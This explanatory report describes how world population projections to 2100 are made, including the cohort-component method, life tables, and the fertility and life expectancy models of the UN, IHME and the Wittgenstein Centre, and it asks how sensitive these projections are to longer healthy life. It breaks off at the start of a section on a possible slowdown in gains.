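# World population projections to 2100 and their sensitivity to longer healthy life

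## How a population projection is made

A population projection calculates future population from stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration. The best-known projections come from the Population Division of the United Nations. Its central figure for the end of the century is about 10.2 billion people (United Nations, 2024), which already includes some increase in life expectancy. To estimate how that figure would change if people lived much longer in good health, one has to know how the calculation handles deaths that come later than expected.

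All the long-term global projections use the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same year or span of years, and the components are births, deaths and migration, the three things that change a population's size. *A Guide to Global Population Projections* (O'Neill, Balk and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to the English economist Edwin Cannan in 1895. Whelpton revived it in 1936. In 1945 Leslie put it into mathematical form and Notestein used it to project the population of the whole world. Earlier world projections took an estimate of the total population and extended its growth rate. That approach cannot show the effect of longer lives, because it includes neither ages nor deaths.

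The bookkeeping underneath is one line, which demographers call the balancing equation:

population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration

Net migration is arrivals minus departures. For the world as a whole it is zero (International Union for the Scientific Study of Population, *Cohort-component population projections*). The cohort-component method calculates births, deaths and migration separately for each age group, because a person's chances of dying, moving or having a child depend heavily on age.

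### Two rounds by hand

This example uses an invented population of 1,000 people in four age groups, each 25 years wide, so one round of the calculation covers 25 years. In each round, 5% of people aged 0–24 die, as do 10% of those aged 25–49, half of those aged 50–74 and everyone aged 75–99. The people in the 25–49 group at the end of a round have 1.05 children each, or 2.1 per couple. To keep the arithmetic short, the example combines the sexes and assumes every newborn survives to the end of the round.

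The projection first subtracts deaths: 20 of the 400 people aged 0–24, 30 of the 300 aged 25–49, 100 of the 200 aged 50–74 and all 100 aged 75–99, for a total of 250. The survivors then move up one age group, so 380 people are now 25–49, 270 are 50–74 and 100 are 75–99. Next, 20 immigrants aged 25–49 arrive, bringing that group to 400. Those 400 people have 420 children, who form the new youngest group. The total population is now 1,000 − 250 + 20 + 420 = 1,190.

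The second round starts from that result, and this time nobody migrates. In the four groups, 21, 40, 135 and 100 people die, 296 in all. The survivors move up, the 399 people now aged 25–49 have 419 children, and the total reaches 1,313.

| Age group | Start | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 400 | 420 | 419 |
| 25–49 | 300 | 400 | 399 |
| 50–74 | 200 | 270 | 360 |
| 75–99 | 100 | 100 | 135 |
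| Total | 1,000 | 1,190 | 1,313 |

A real projection has the same structure but far more rows. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) covers 237 countries and areas, separates the population by sex and single year of age from 0 to 130, and advances one calendar year at a time until the end of 2100. Its methodology report describes the method as "not a complete projection method on its own", because it needs future rates of birth, death and migration as inputs. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty in a projection comes almost entirely from the starting data and the assumed rates rather than from the arithmetic.

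### Death rates and life expectancy

In a real projection the shares of people who die come from a life table. For each age x the table gives the probability q(x) that a person who reaches that age will die before the next birthday, and the number l(x) of people still alive at that age out of 100,000 births. Each row follows from the one above it:

l(x+1) = l(x) × (1 − q(x))

Life expectancy at birth is the total number of years that the 100,000 live, divided by 100,000. In the invented population, of every 100 newborns, 100 live through the first age group, 95 through the second, 85.5 through the third and 42.75 through the last. Together they live 323.25 periods of 25 years, or about 81 years each.

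There are two ways to choose the death rates for the table, and they give quite different answers. Period life expectancy applies a single year's death rates to a whole lifetime. Cohort life expectancy uses the rates that people born in the same year actually face as they age. In the UK, girls born in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2, according to *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). For boys the figures are 79.4 and 86.9. The ONS explains the gap with the example of a woman aged 26 in 2026. Her period figure combines the 2026 death rates at ages 26, 27, 28 and so on, and gives her 58.0 more years. Her cohort figure combines the rate at 26 in 2026, at 27 in 2027, at 28 in 2028 and so on. It gives her 62.6 more years, because the statisticians expect death rates to keep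 falling.

A period life expectancy of 83 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90 can therefore describe the same babies under the same assumptions, and "ten more years of life" means little unless the speaker says which measure they are using. The UN publishes period life expectancies. A cohort figure for people still alive is partly a projection. For the girls born in 2024, it ranges from 87.1 to 94.0 years, depending on how fast the ONS assumes death rates will fall.

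Among adults, death rates rise with age in a regular way. The Gompertz law, after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, puts it in a formula:

μ(x) = a · e^(bx)

Here μ(x) is the death rate at age x. The intercept, a, is the adult death rate extrapolated back to age zero (real infants die at a higher rate). The slope, b, sets how steeply the rate climbs with age. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line, ln μ(x) = ln a + bx. The rate doubles every (ln 2)/b years. In humans it doubles roughly every eight years, so b is about 0.087 and the risk of death grows by about 9% with each year of age. If 1 person in 1,000 dies at age 40, then 2 do at 48, 4 at 56 and 32 at 80, and a is about 0.00003.

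Halving the death rate at every adult age would give each adult the risk of someone eight years younger, so even such a large medical advance would add only about eight years to life expectancy. Slowed ageing would instead lower b, while postponed ageing would leave b unchanged and start the rise in death rates later. The law is only an approximation at the oldest ages, where death rates seem to rise more slowly. For ages 110 to 130, the UN Population Division uses a different curve, the Kannisto model, in which death rates keep rising but at a slowing pace.

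### Births, replacement and momentum

Projections describe births with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through all her childbearing years at the birth rates of a single year. It is the sum of that year's birth rates at each age. Like period life expectancy, it describes a hypothetical person, because no woman passes through all those ages in one calendar year.

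Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate at which each generation is the same size as the last. It is about 2.1 where few people die young. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a woman needs 2.05 children on average to have one daughter. The rest of the 2.1 makes up for girls who die before they can have children, so replacement fertility is higher where child deaths are common. Where nearly all girls already reach adulthood, longer life can barely lower it, because it would still be 2.05 if no girl died young.

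The invented population had almost exactly replacement fertility from the start, yet it grew by 31% in 50 years. Immigration explains part of that growth, but without the 20 immigrants the total would still have reached 1,254 after 50 years and 1,287 after 75, before it stopped growing. This is population momentum, growth that continues because many people are young. The older groups were smaller at the start than the youngest, which had 400 people, and they grew as those 400 aged into them. In the table, all the growth between year 25 and year 50 is among people over 50, whose number rises from 370 to 495, while the number under 50 falls from 820 to 818.

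Momentum eventually runs out, because constant birth and death rates without migration lead to a fixed age structure, whatever the population looked like at the start. The mathematician Alfred Lotka proved this, and the course notes *Stable population model* go through his argument step by step. Momentum also works in reverse, so a population with few young people keeps shrinking for decades after its fertility has recovered to replacement.

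### Healthy years and the date of death

Healthy lifespan is the number of years a person lives before serious disease or disability, while lifespan is the number of years before death. Medicine can lengthen either one without the other, but people who write about ageing often treat them as the same. The difference matters for population size because the balancing equation has no term for health. It counts only deaths and emigration as losses, since the only ways to leave a population, according to IUSSP, "are to emigrate or to die".

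Suppose that at the start of the second round a new drug kept all 270 people aged 50–74 free of disease until they died, but half of them still died before reaching the oldest group. Then 135 people would reach that group and the total would still be 1,313. Now suppose the drug also cut the share who die from a half to a fifth. Then 216 people would reach the oldest group and the total would be 1,394, whether they spent the extra years in good health or bad. A promise of "ten more healthy years" could therefore mean anything from no change in population to a large one. Better health could also affect the population indirectly, if healthier people had more children or moved abroad more often, but the person making the projection has to enter that effect as a change in births or migration.

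### Projection, scenario and forecast

A projection is correct if its arithmetic follows from its assumptions. It is a forecast only if its makers present those assumptions as the likely ones. The course notes *Population projections* take this distinction from the UN's demographic dictionary. A scenario is the set of assumptions. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) uses the terms more loosely, following what it calls the usual convention of referring to a medium projection as a forecast. The strict distinction is useful when projecting very long lives, because a demographer can calculate what would happen if ageing stopped in 2030 without believing that it will.

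The UN Population Division publishes thirteen fixed scenarios. Eight differ only in fertility. Another, the constant-mortality scenario, freezes death rates at their 2024 level and leaves everything else as in the medium scenario, so the gap between the two totals measures the effect of the expected fall in death rates. A "momentum" scenario also freezes death rates, sets fertility to replacement level immediately and stops migration, leaving age structure as the only source of change. Three of the thirteen hold death rates constant and the other ten use the medium path, so none has people living longer than in the medium scenario. The Division also runs 2,000 randomly varied paths for each country, and life expectancy rises faster in some of them, but it bases their spread on the historical record, which has no precedent for a treatment for ageing.

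### A small working model

In May 2026, the website Our World in Data released a browser tool that lets users project populations with a longer life expectancy than the UN assumes. It applies the cohort-component method to one country at a time. The user chooses a total fertility rate, a life expectancy at birth and a net migration rate for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the tool joins those points with straight lines, starting from the UN's data for 2023.

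A single life expectancy figure does not give the death rate at each age, so the tool has to derive a full set of rates from it. Bachler, Mersmann and Ritchie (2026), in *Population projection tool*, take the average pattern of death rates by age over 2004–2023 and scale it until the resulting life expectancy matches the chosen one. They do this separately for women and men, so that the gap between the sexes stays at its recent size. Death rates fall proportionally more at young and middle ages than at the oldest, as they have in the past. Above age 85, a smoothing rule keeps the rates plausible.

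The model reproduces the UN's projections well for one so simple. When Bachler and colleagues fed in the UN's own assumptions and compared the populations of 237 countries and territories in 2100, the median difference from the UN's totals was 2.4% and the mean difference was 5.1%. Almost 80% of the countries came within 5%. The largest differences were in very small territories and in places such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose populations depend on migrant labour. Bachler and colleagues point out that the comparison tests only the arithmetic, not whether the UN's assumptions will come true. It also covers only the life expectancies that the UN expects, so the model is untested at life expectancies of 110 or 120.

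The model warrants caution at very high life expectancies. Bachler and colleagues relax the smoothing rule above age 85 when a user enters such a value, and they warn that the results are often implausible. The model also fixes the age pattern of births, so women in it never have children later because they expect to live longer.

Our World in Data's *South Korea’s population is set to shrink* (2026) gives an extreme example. The UN expects the country's population to fall from about 52 million in 2026 to 22 million in 2100. If fertility and migration followed the UN's projections, life expectancy would have to rise from 83 to 130 years by 2050 to hold the population steady, and after some decades low fertility would still cause it to shrink. In this scenario, the median age in 2100 would be 82, and in most years almost nobody would die.

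In the Gompertz formula, with adult death rates doubling every eight years of age, adding 47 years of life by scaling alone would mean halving those rates nearly six times, to about a sixtieth of their present level. The UN Population Division's standard life tables extend only to a life expectancy of 115 years, and the software it uses to split them into single years of age does not work beyond that point.

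## What the main projections say about 2100 and why they differ

The three research groups with the best-known projections to 2100 all expect the world's population to peak before then. The UN Population Division puts the peak at about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. In *The Lancet* in 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington put it at 9.73 billion in 2064. KC, Dhakad and colleagues (2024), in *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections*, expect 10.13 billion in 2080. They work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna and at the Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research partnership that includes IIASA.

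| | UN, 2024 | IHME, 2020 | IIASA/Wittgenstein, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 9.73 billion, 2064 | 10.13 billion, 2080 |
| Total in 2100 | 10.2 billion | 8.8 billion | 9.9 billion |
| Stated uncertainty | 80% chance of a peak this century | 95% interval for 2100: 6.8 to 11.8 billion | Scenarios for 2100: 7.4 to 14.5 billion |
| Long-run fertility | 1.62 on average in countries past their decline | 1.66 worldwide in 2100 | 1.75 in every country by 2200 |

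The UN usually updates its figures every two years, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), so the next revision would have been expected in 2026. But in September 2026, the UN still listed the 2024 revision as its flagship report.

The main projections differ little until the middle of the century. KC and colleagues compared their central scenario with the UN's 2022 revision and found similar totals until 2060. The UN Population Division expects population momentum to add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, which is 79% of the total increase, and attributes another 19% to falling death rates. World fertility contributes almost nothing because it is already close to replacement, at 2.25 children per woman in 2024. Most people alive in 2100 will have been born after the projections were made, so the totals for that year depend on how many children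 each group of researchers expects them and their parents to have.

### The UN's model of decline and partial recovery

The UN divides a country's fertility history into three phases: high fertility, a long decline, and low fertility. Every country has at least begun the decline, so the UN models only the last two phases.

During the decline, next year's total fertility rate depends on this year's:

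f(t+1) = f(t) − d(f(t)) + random deviation

Here f(t) is the total fertility rate in year t, and d is the expected drop, which varies with the level of fertility. In most countries the drop was largest soon after the decline began and shrank as fertility approached replacement. The UN Population Division uses a Bayesian hierarchical model to estimate a separate curve d for each country from its own record since 1950 and the records of all other countries that have been through a decline. If a country has only a short record of decline, its curve depends mostly on the other countries' records, and its own data count for more as they accumulate.

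The decline ends, by the UN's definition, once fertility has fallen below two children per woman and the five-year average has then risen twice in a row. By 2023, 39 countries and territories had met that test. From then on the model pulls fertility towards a long-run level:

f(t+1) = m + r × (f(t) − m) + random deviation

The long-run level m differs between countries. The number r lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly fertility returns to m. With invented values of m = 1.6 and r = 0.95, expected fertility in a country now at 1.2 children per woman would rise to 1.22 next year and close half the gap to m in about 14 years.

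Across the 39 countries, long-run fertility averages 1.62 children per woman, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.85, so the recovery stops well short of replacement level. Up to its 2010 revision, the UN assumed a larger recovery, with a long-run level of 1.85. In the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, the UN Population Division now expects fertility to reach only 1.4 in 2100, which is still a quarter of a child more than if each country stayed at its 2023 level.

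A weakness of the evidence for even this much recovery is that it comes only from countries where fertility has already recovered at least once, since that is how a country joins the 39. South Korea, with fewer than 0.75 children per woman, is not among them. The UN Population Division partly allows for this by projecting that fertility will stay low in the near future wherever it has long been low with no sign of a rise. It also acknowledges that fertility has not recovered everywhere.

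Many demographers are more sceptical. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the UN Population Division and IIASA surveyed them about the future of fertility. KC and colleagues report that respondents thought it quite likely that very low fertility would persist without a rebound. Respondents also expected fertility in high-fertility countries to fall more slowly than the projections assume. The first expectation would lower the projected world total and the second would raise it, so together they do not necessarily imply a smaller population.

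### Schooling, contraception and expert judgement

IHME starts from a different measure, completed cohort fertility, which is the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by age 50. Unlike the total fertility rate, it does not dip when women have the same number of children but later in life. IHME relates it to women's average years of schooling and to the share of women wanting contraception who have a modern method. It then projects these two factors and uses them to project fertility.

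IHME's model has no separate phase in which fertility recovers. Fertility falls quickly in sub-Saharan Africa as schooling spreads, and it stays low in countries where it is already low, so IHME projects fewer people than the UN in both groups of countries. The projection depends heavily on education and contraception. IHME calculated that if every country met the UN's development targets for both, the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2100.

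The Wittgenstein Centre relies more on expert judgement. Demographers answered a survey about future fertility in 2010–2011, and smaller groups of specialists used the answers to set values for 2050 and 2100. KC and colleagues updated the starting points to about 2020 and largely kept those later values. For 63 low-fertility countries, they draw a straight line from recent fertility to the 2050 value, in some cases through a 2030 value. For China, where fertility fell faster than anyone on the project had expected, they set new values of 1.1 children per woman in 2022, 1.2 in 2030 and 1.4 in 2050. From 2050 on, fertility in all countries converges slowly, reaching 1.75 in 2200.

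The Centre also divides each population into six levels of education, from no schooling to post-secondary. It assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen to 1.8 children per woman, the gaps between these groups move towards fixed ratios. At those ratios, women with at most primary schooling have 1.42 times as many children as women with post-secondary education, women with lower secondary education have 1.35 times as many, and women with upper secondary education have 1.14 times as many.

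Those ratios mean that average fertility can fall even if fertility stays the same within each education group. If women with post-secondary education have 1.5 children each, the other groups have 1.71, 2.03 and 2.13, in descending order of schooling. With the mix of schooling that KC and colleagues expect among the world's adults in 2050, when 29% have post-secondary education, the average is 1.79. With the mix they expect in 2100, when 48% do, it is 1.66.

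This mechanism has little effect in the central scenario, because KC and colleagues start with the experts' fertility path and fit the education groups to it. It matters more in the other scenarios, which belong to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about the world's development that climate researchers use. In the sustainability pathway, schooling expands rapidly, fertility and death rates both fall fast, and the population peaks below 8.5 billion in 2050, then falls to 7.4 billion by 2100. In the stalled-development pathway, enrolment rates stay where they are, fertility and death rates both fall slowly, and the population reaches 14.5 billion by 2100 and is still growing.

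### Births account for most of the gap

The stalled-development scenario has almost twice as many people in 2100 as the sustainable one, even though its people die younger, because its additional births more than offset the earlier deaths.

The UN projects 1.4 billion more people in 2100 than IHME does. Both projections start from nearly the same population, and migration doesn't change the world total, so the difference must come from births or deaths.

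In the central scenario of KC and colleagues, about 9.5 billion people are born between 2020 and 2100. Most would still be alive in 2100, when the oldest would be 80. About a sixth fewer births would therefore lower the 2100 population by 1.4 billion. That is roughly a third of a child fewer per woman, or somewhat less, because a smaller generation also has fewer mothers.

Differences in life expectancy are too small to explain the whole gap. One extra year of life expectancy adds roughly one year's births to the population, which is between 93 and 134 million people at the birth numbers in that scenario. Life expectancy in IHME's projection would therefore have to be 10 to 15 years lower than in the UN's, and the two are much closer than that. The UN Population Division says only that fertility assumptions help to explain some of the differences between institutions.

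Similar world totals can also hide large disagreements about single countries. The UN expects China's population to fall by 786 million by 2100, to about 630 million. The Wittgenstein projection by KC and colleagues puts it at 800 million, partly because it assumes China's fertility will recover to 1.4 births per woman by 2050. The UN expects countries whose populations have already peaked, including China, to average 1.4 only in 2100. The Wittgenstein projection is therefore about 170 million higher than the UN's for China but about 300 million lower for the world, which makes it about 470 million lower for all other countries combined.

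### From simulated futures to prediction intervals

The UN's central figure is a summary of many simulations. For each country, the UN Population Division generates 2,000 fertility paths, which differ in how fast fertility declines, when the decline ends and how fertility randomly deviates from year to year. The Division combines these with simulated paths of life expectancy and, since the 2024 revision, of migration. It then uses the cohort-component method to calculate the population from each combination, which gives 2,000 possible populations for every country and year.

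Ranking those 2,000 results from smallest to largest gives the prediction intervals. The 80% interval leaves out the lowest 200 and the highest 200, and the 95% interval leaves out 50 at each end. Other probabilities come from counting simulations, so an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century means that it does so in about 1,600 of the 2,000. The UN Population Division says the peak will probably come between the mid-2060s and 2100.

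The UN expects the populations of 48 countries and areas, including Brazil and Turkey, to peak between 2025 and 2054. Together they had 825 million inhabitants in 2024. The central projection for 2100 is 690 million, with a 95% interval of 583 to 834 million. The interval extends further above the central figure than below it because more children now means more parents, and therefore more births, later. For the world as a whole, the UN's 2022 revision gave a 95% interval of 8.9 to 12.4 billion in 2100.

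The width of an interval for world population also depends on how much the errors in country projections go in the same direction. Suppose there were 100 countries with 100 million people each, and each country's projection had a typical error of 20 million. If the errors were independent, most would cancel out, and the typical error for the world would be 200 million, or 2%. If they all went in the same direction, it would be 2 billion, or 20%. Fertility has recently fallen faster than expected in many countries at the same time, which suggests that assuming independent errors would make the interval far too narrow.

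The intervals show how widely outcomes would range if the future varied about as much as the period since 1950 did. The UN Population Division states the main condition for its projection, which is that the circumstances that have favoured falling fertility persist. Its central path could be too low if contraceptive use stopped spreading or large families became popular again, and too high if girls' education progressed faster. The model also caps long-run average fertility at 2.1 children per woman, which almost rules out a lasting worldwide return to larger families. Past data also give little guidance on the effects of a new kind of war, pandemic or medical treatment.

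The intervals also depend on the model itself being correct. IHME's central figure of 8.8 billion falls just below the 95% interval of the UN's 2022 revision, which makes it very unlikely under the UN's model, even though two competent teams used much the same data. IHME's interval, from 6.8 to 11.8 billion, is 5 billion wide, compared with 3.5 billion for the UN's.

The Wittgenstein scenarios cover an even wider range. KC and colleagues found that only the central one of the five fell within the UN's 95% interval. This conflicts less with the UN projection than IHME's forecast does, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the scenarios. They describe what would follow from five courses of development, some chosen to be extreme.

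### How the figures for 2100 have moved

The UN Population Division now expects about 700 million (6%) fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade ago. Its projection rose from 10.9 billion in the 2012 revision to 11.2 billion in the 2015 and 2017 revisions before falling. The figures for later revisions come from Voronoi, a website for sharing charts. The 2019 revision projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. The 2022 revision projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 revision lowered it to just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

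The UN now puts the chance that world population growth will end this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade ago, though its projected totals have changed less. When the projected curve is nearly flat, a slight downward shift turns slow growth into slow decline, so a modest change in the expected total can greatly change that probability.

Most of the revision came from changes in fertility. Fertility fell further than the UN had expected in several of the largest countries, above all China, and slightly faster than expected in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, including Nigeria and Kenya. It fell more slowly than expected in Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which offset some of the revision.

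Over the same period, the Wittgenstein Centre's central scenario for 2100 rose from 9.0 billion people in the 2013 version to 9.3 billion in the 2018 version and 9.9 billion in the latest. KC and colleagues give two main reasons. The world had about 200 million more people in 2020 than the 2013 version had projected, and in many African countries fertility fell more slowly than expected while child deaths fell faster. Their figure for Africa in 2100 rose from 2.6 to 3.6 billion.

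The projections for some countries changed substantially. Pakistan's projected population in 2100 rose from 314 to 491 million, and Egypt's and Ethiopia's rose by about half. Egypt's fertility had climbed from 3.0 children per woman in 2008 to 3.5 in 2014, against the general trend.

The two organisations' totals for 2100 have therefore moved towards each other, from about 1.9 billion apart in 2013 to about 0.3 billion apart now. This is weak evidence that either is right, because KC and colleagues take their starting populations from the UN and both organisations expect very low fertility to recover somewhat. If the surveyed demographers are right that it will not, both totals are too high on that account.

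In about ten years, with no medical breakthrough, new data on births and deaths shifted the two central estimates for 2100 by 0.7 and 0.9 billion. A treatment for ageing that added half a billion people would change the estimates less than an ordinary decade of revisions.

### After 2100

Projected populations keep changing after 2100. In November 2026 the demographer Samir KC, who also led the 2024 update, published an extension of the Wittgenstein scenarios to 2300. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) reports that the population in the central scenario falls by only 2.4% between its peak and 2100, then by another 58% over the next two centuries, to about 4.2 billion.

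Most of this follows from the long-run fertility of 1.75. Replacement is 2.1, so each generation is five-sixths the size of the one before. If a generation lasts 30 years, two centuries contain between six and seven generations, and this decline alone would shrink a population to about 30% of its original size. KC's figure is higher, at 42%. One reason is that the world does not start with the age structure that such low fertility eventually produces, since 23 countries, with 28% of the world's people, peak only after 2100.

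Small changes in assumed fertility have very large effects over two centuries. On the same rough calculation, 1.50 children per woman would leave 11% of the starting population, while 2.00 would leave 72%. KC ran both values as variants. No data can show which will hold in the 23rd century, and demographers who favour a recovery to 1.75 are extrapolating from a few decades of experience in a few dozen countries.

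The other scenarios end up much further apart by 2300, with about 1 billion people in the sustainability pathway and in a similar one with more migration, and more than 15 billion in the stalled-development pathway. IIASA describes this as a 16-fold gap, up from 1.6-fold in 2100, although the 2100 gap is almost twofold based on the totals in the 2024 working paper. KC left out the fifth pathway, in which inequality persists, because he assumes that all countries converge on a common fertility rate and life expectancy within each scenario. KC (2026) stresses in *Humanity after the peak*, an earlier version of the work, that even the decline to 1 billion is not an extinction scenario.

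Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, two of the statisticians behind the UN's method, extended it to 2300 in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Their median projection is 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300, with a range of 2 to 26 billion for 2300, according to *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, an article by the American campaign group Population Connection. In their model, world fertility declines until 2250 and then stabilises below replacement, at a different level in each country.

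Their median for 2300 is 3.3 billion above KC's central figure. Part of that gap appears by 2100, when they project 1.2 billion more people than KC and almost a billion more than the UN's current revision. Their range is more informative than the median. Although it comes from a model with explicit probabilities, it runs from a quarter of today's population to more than three times today's population.

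All these projections keep fertility below replacement in the long run, at least in their central versions. In *Long-term population projections* (*PLoS One*, 2024), Dean Spears, Sangita Vyas and colleagues added scenarios in which fertility eventually returns to replacement. They calculate that if it never does, the world will have had more than 2 billion people for only about 400 years. If it does, the population levels off at a size that depends on when the rise begins. At 1.75 children per woman, each generation that passes before the recovery lowers that final size by about a sixth.

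## How much longer life the projections already assume

Projections for 2100 differ mainly in their assumptions about births, but each also assumes a future life expectancy. Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, points out that they all assume life expectancy will keep rising, despite threats such as climate change, water scarcity, conflict and new diseases. A treatment for ageing would therefore change a projection only if it lengthened life by more than demographers had already assumed.

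The UN expects life expectancy in Japan to rise from about 85 years now to 94.4 by 2100. If a drug raised it to 100 by then, the drug would account for 5.6 of the roughly 15 years gained.

| Life expectancy at birth | Now | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 73.3 (2024) | about 77 | 81.7 |
| Japan | 85.1 (2026) | 88.4 | 94.4 |

These are period life expectancies for both sexes combined, from the UN's 2024 revision. The UN Population Division gives 73.3 years for the world in 2024 and 77.4 in 2054, so the 2050 figure is about 77. NBC News reported the world figure for 2100. The Japanese figures come from Visic's *Japan Population Pyramid (2026)*, which also reports that the UN has postponed its next revision from 2026 to 2027.

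World life expectancy rises by 8.4 years between 2024 and 2100 in this projection. It rose by the same amount between 1995 and 2024, so the UN expects the same gain to take more than twice as long. The assumed progress is still large. Japan gains 9.3 years, which by the Gompertz law means that the death rate falls by about 55% at every adult age. Countries still differ widely in 2100, with values from 64.7 to 94.7 years in Our World in Data's *Life expectancy, including UN projections*.

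The UN Population Division expects the populations of some countries, such as Brazil and Turkey, to peak between 2025 and 2054. Assumed falls in death rates account for 72% of the growth it projects in these countries by 2054.

### How the UN projects life expectancy

The UN Population Division starts with women. Each year's life expectancy is the previous year's plus an expected gain and a random deviation:

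e(t+1) = e(t) + g(e(t)) + random deviation

Here e(t) is women's life expectancy in year t, and g is the expected gain, which depends on the level already reached. At low levels, gains are small while hygiene and nutrition slowly improve. Gains grow when vaccination, clean water and basic medical care prevent many child deaths. They later shrink because most of the remaining deaths come from chronic diseases at older ages, and saving an older person adds fewer years than saving a child.

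The sum of two S-shaped curves, called logistic curves, gives g this shape. In simplified notation:

g(e) = k / (1 + exp(−(e − c₁)/w₁)) − (k − z) / (1 + exp(−(e − c₂)/w₂))

The number k is roughly the largest annual gain, and z is the gain that remains at very high life expectancies. Gains have made half their rise when life expectancy reaches c₁ and half their fall when it reaches c₂, while w₁ and w₂ set how gradual the rise and fall are. With invented values of k = 0.5, z = 0.125, c₁ = 35, c₂ = 70 and both widths equal to 5, women gain 0.47 years per calendar year at a life expectancy of 50, 0.23 at 75 and 0.13 at 88. Because z is above zero, the gains shrink but never stop, so the model sets no ceiling on life expectancy.

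To project life expectancy, the UN Population Division fits a separate curve for each country, as it does for fertility. It leaves out 2020 to 2023 so that COVID-19 does not distort the long-run trend (Our World in Data, *Life expectancy at birth, projections*, 2024). For each country, it generates 800,000 possible curves and uses a sample of them to simulate 10,000 paths of life expectancy. The medium scenario uses the average path.

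For long-lived countries, the result for 2100 depends mainly on z. Few populations have reached such high life expectancies, so past life expectancies are little help in estimating z, and the UN uses maximum ages at death instead. In countries such as Sweden and Norway, the highest age at which any woman died has risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970. The UN reasons that the average length of life cannot rise faster than the maximum forever, so it caps z to keep the typical long-run gain at about 1.25 years per decade. Japan's projected gain of 9.3 years in 74 years is almost exactly that rate.

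The reasoning is sound in the very long run but has little bearing on this century. If the average were 85 and rose by 2.5 years per decade, while the maximum were 110 and rose half as fast, the average would take 200 years to catch up. Deaths would have to fall within an ever narrower range of ages along the way. That may be a good reason to doubt so fast a rise, but it is a separate argument.

The UN calculates men's life expectancy by subtracting a projected gap between the sexes from the women's figure. The gap tends to narrow once women's life expectancy reaches about 75. Above 86, roughly the highest level yet observed, the UN holds the gap constant on average because it has little evidence about the gap at those levels.

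The UN also overrides the model where its staff find the results implausible. In the 2024 revision, they judged the projected life expectancy too high in 56 countries and areas, including Brazil and Nigeria, and too low in 24, including Pakistan, the Netherlands and Japan. In those cases they restricted the curve's parameters to values based on the leading countries of the region. Japan's 94.4 years therefore depends partly on their judgement, and the unadjusted model would have given a lower figure.

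### From life expectancy to death rates

The UN then converts each projected life expectancy into death rates by age. For 25 countries with especially good records, including Japan, the UK and the United States, it uses a version of the Lee–Carter method:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) · s(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, a(x) is the recent age pattern of mortality, averaged over 2015–2019, and s(t) is the overall level of mortality. The term b(x) sets how strongly the death rate at each age responds to changes in s. If b were 0.02 at age 30 and 0.01 at age 80, lowering s by 10 would cut the death rate by 18% at 30 and by 10% at 80. The UN lowers s until the resulting life table has the projected life expectancy. It also changes b as mortality falls, so that death rates fall more slowly at young ages and faster at old ones.

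For another 204 countries and areas, the UN uses the typical age pattern of mortality improvement at each level of life expectancy, taken from countries with good data, and gradually blends the result into a standard life table. For the last eight, it uses standard tables alone. Reliable evidence on this pattern is available only up to a life expectancy of 80 to 85 for women and 75 to 80 for men. Beyond that, the UN extends the trends in a straight line, so for many countries in 2100 both the level of mortality and its age pattern are extrapolations.

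The other two research groups project life expectancy differently. IHME forecasts deaths from each cause, using expected trends in social development and in risks such as smoking and high blood pressure. A 2024 study from the Global Burden of Disease project, which IHME leads, put world life expectancy at 78.1 years in 2050, according to loveMONEY's *Where people are predicted to live the longest by 2050*. That is about a year above the UN's figure. The Wittgenstein Centre relies on expert judgement here too. Its 2013 projections assumed that life expectancy in the leading countries would rise by about two years per decade, compared with the UN's long-run rate of 1.25, and that other countries would gradually catch up. The Centre also assumes lower death rates for better-educated people, so its projected life expectancy rises as schooling spreads.

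### The case for continued gains

The UN assumes that life expectancy will rise half as fast in the long run as it has historically. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, 2002) tracks the highest national female life expectancy in each year since 1840. This record rose from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan, by a nearly constant three months per year.

Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that the rise could well continue for decades, partly because it had been so steady. It had kept the same pace as gains from fewer deaths among children gave way to gains from fewer deaths among the old. They also noted that experts who had announced a limit to life expectancy had a poor record. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at just under 65 years, which women in New Zealand had already passed.

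The assumed rate of increase in life expectancy makes a large difference by 2100. The UN puts life expectancy for Japanese women at 88.2 years in 2026. It would reach 106.7 in 2100 if it rose by three months every year, and about 97.5 if it rose at the UN's long-run rate.

The argument is weakest where it extends the past trend into the future. Earlier predictions of a ceiling on life expectancy failed, but that doesn't show that progress will continue at the same rate. The rise in record life expectancy may already have slowed. The UN Population Division cites work by Jacques Vallin and France Meslé, who found that the record has risen more slowly since women's life expectancy in the leading countries passed 75 years in the 1960s. The record also reflects only whichever country is ahead, so it can rise steadily while life expectancy stagnates in many others.

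### The case for a slowdown

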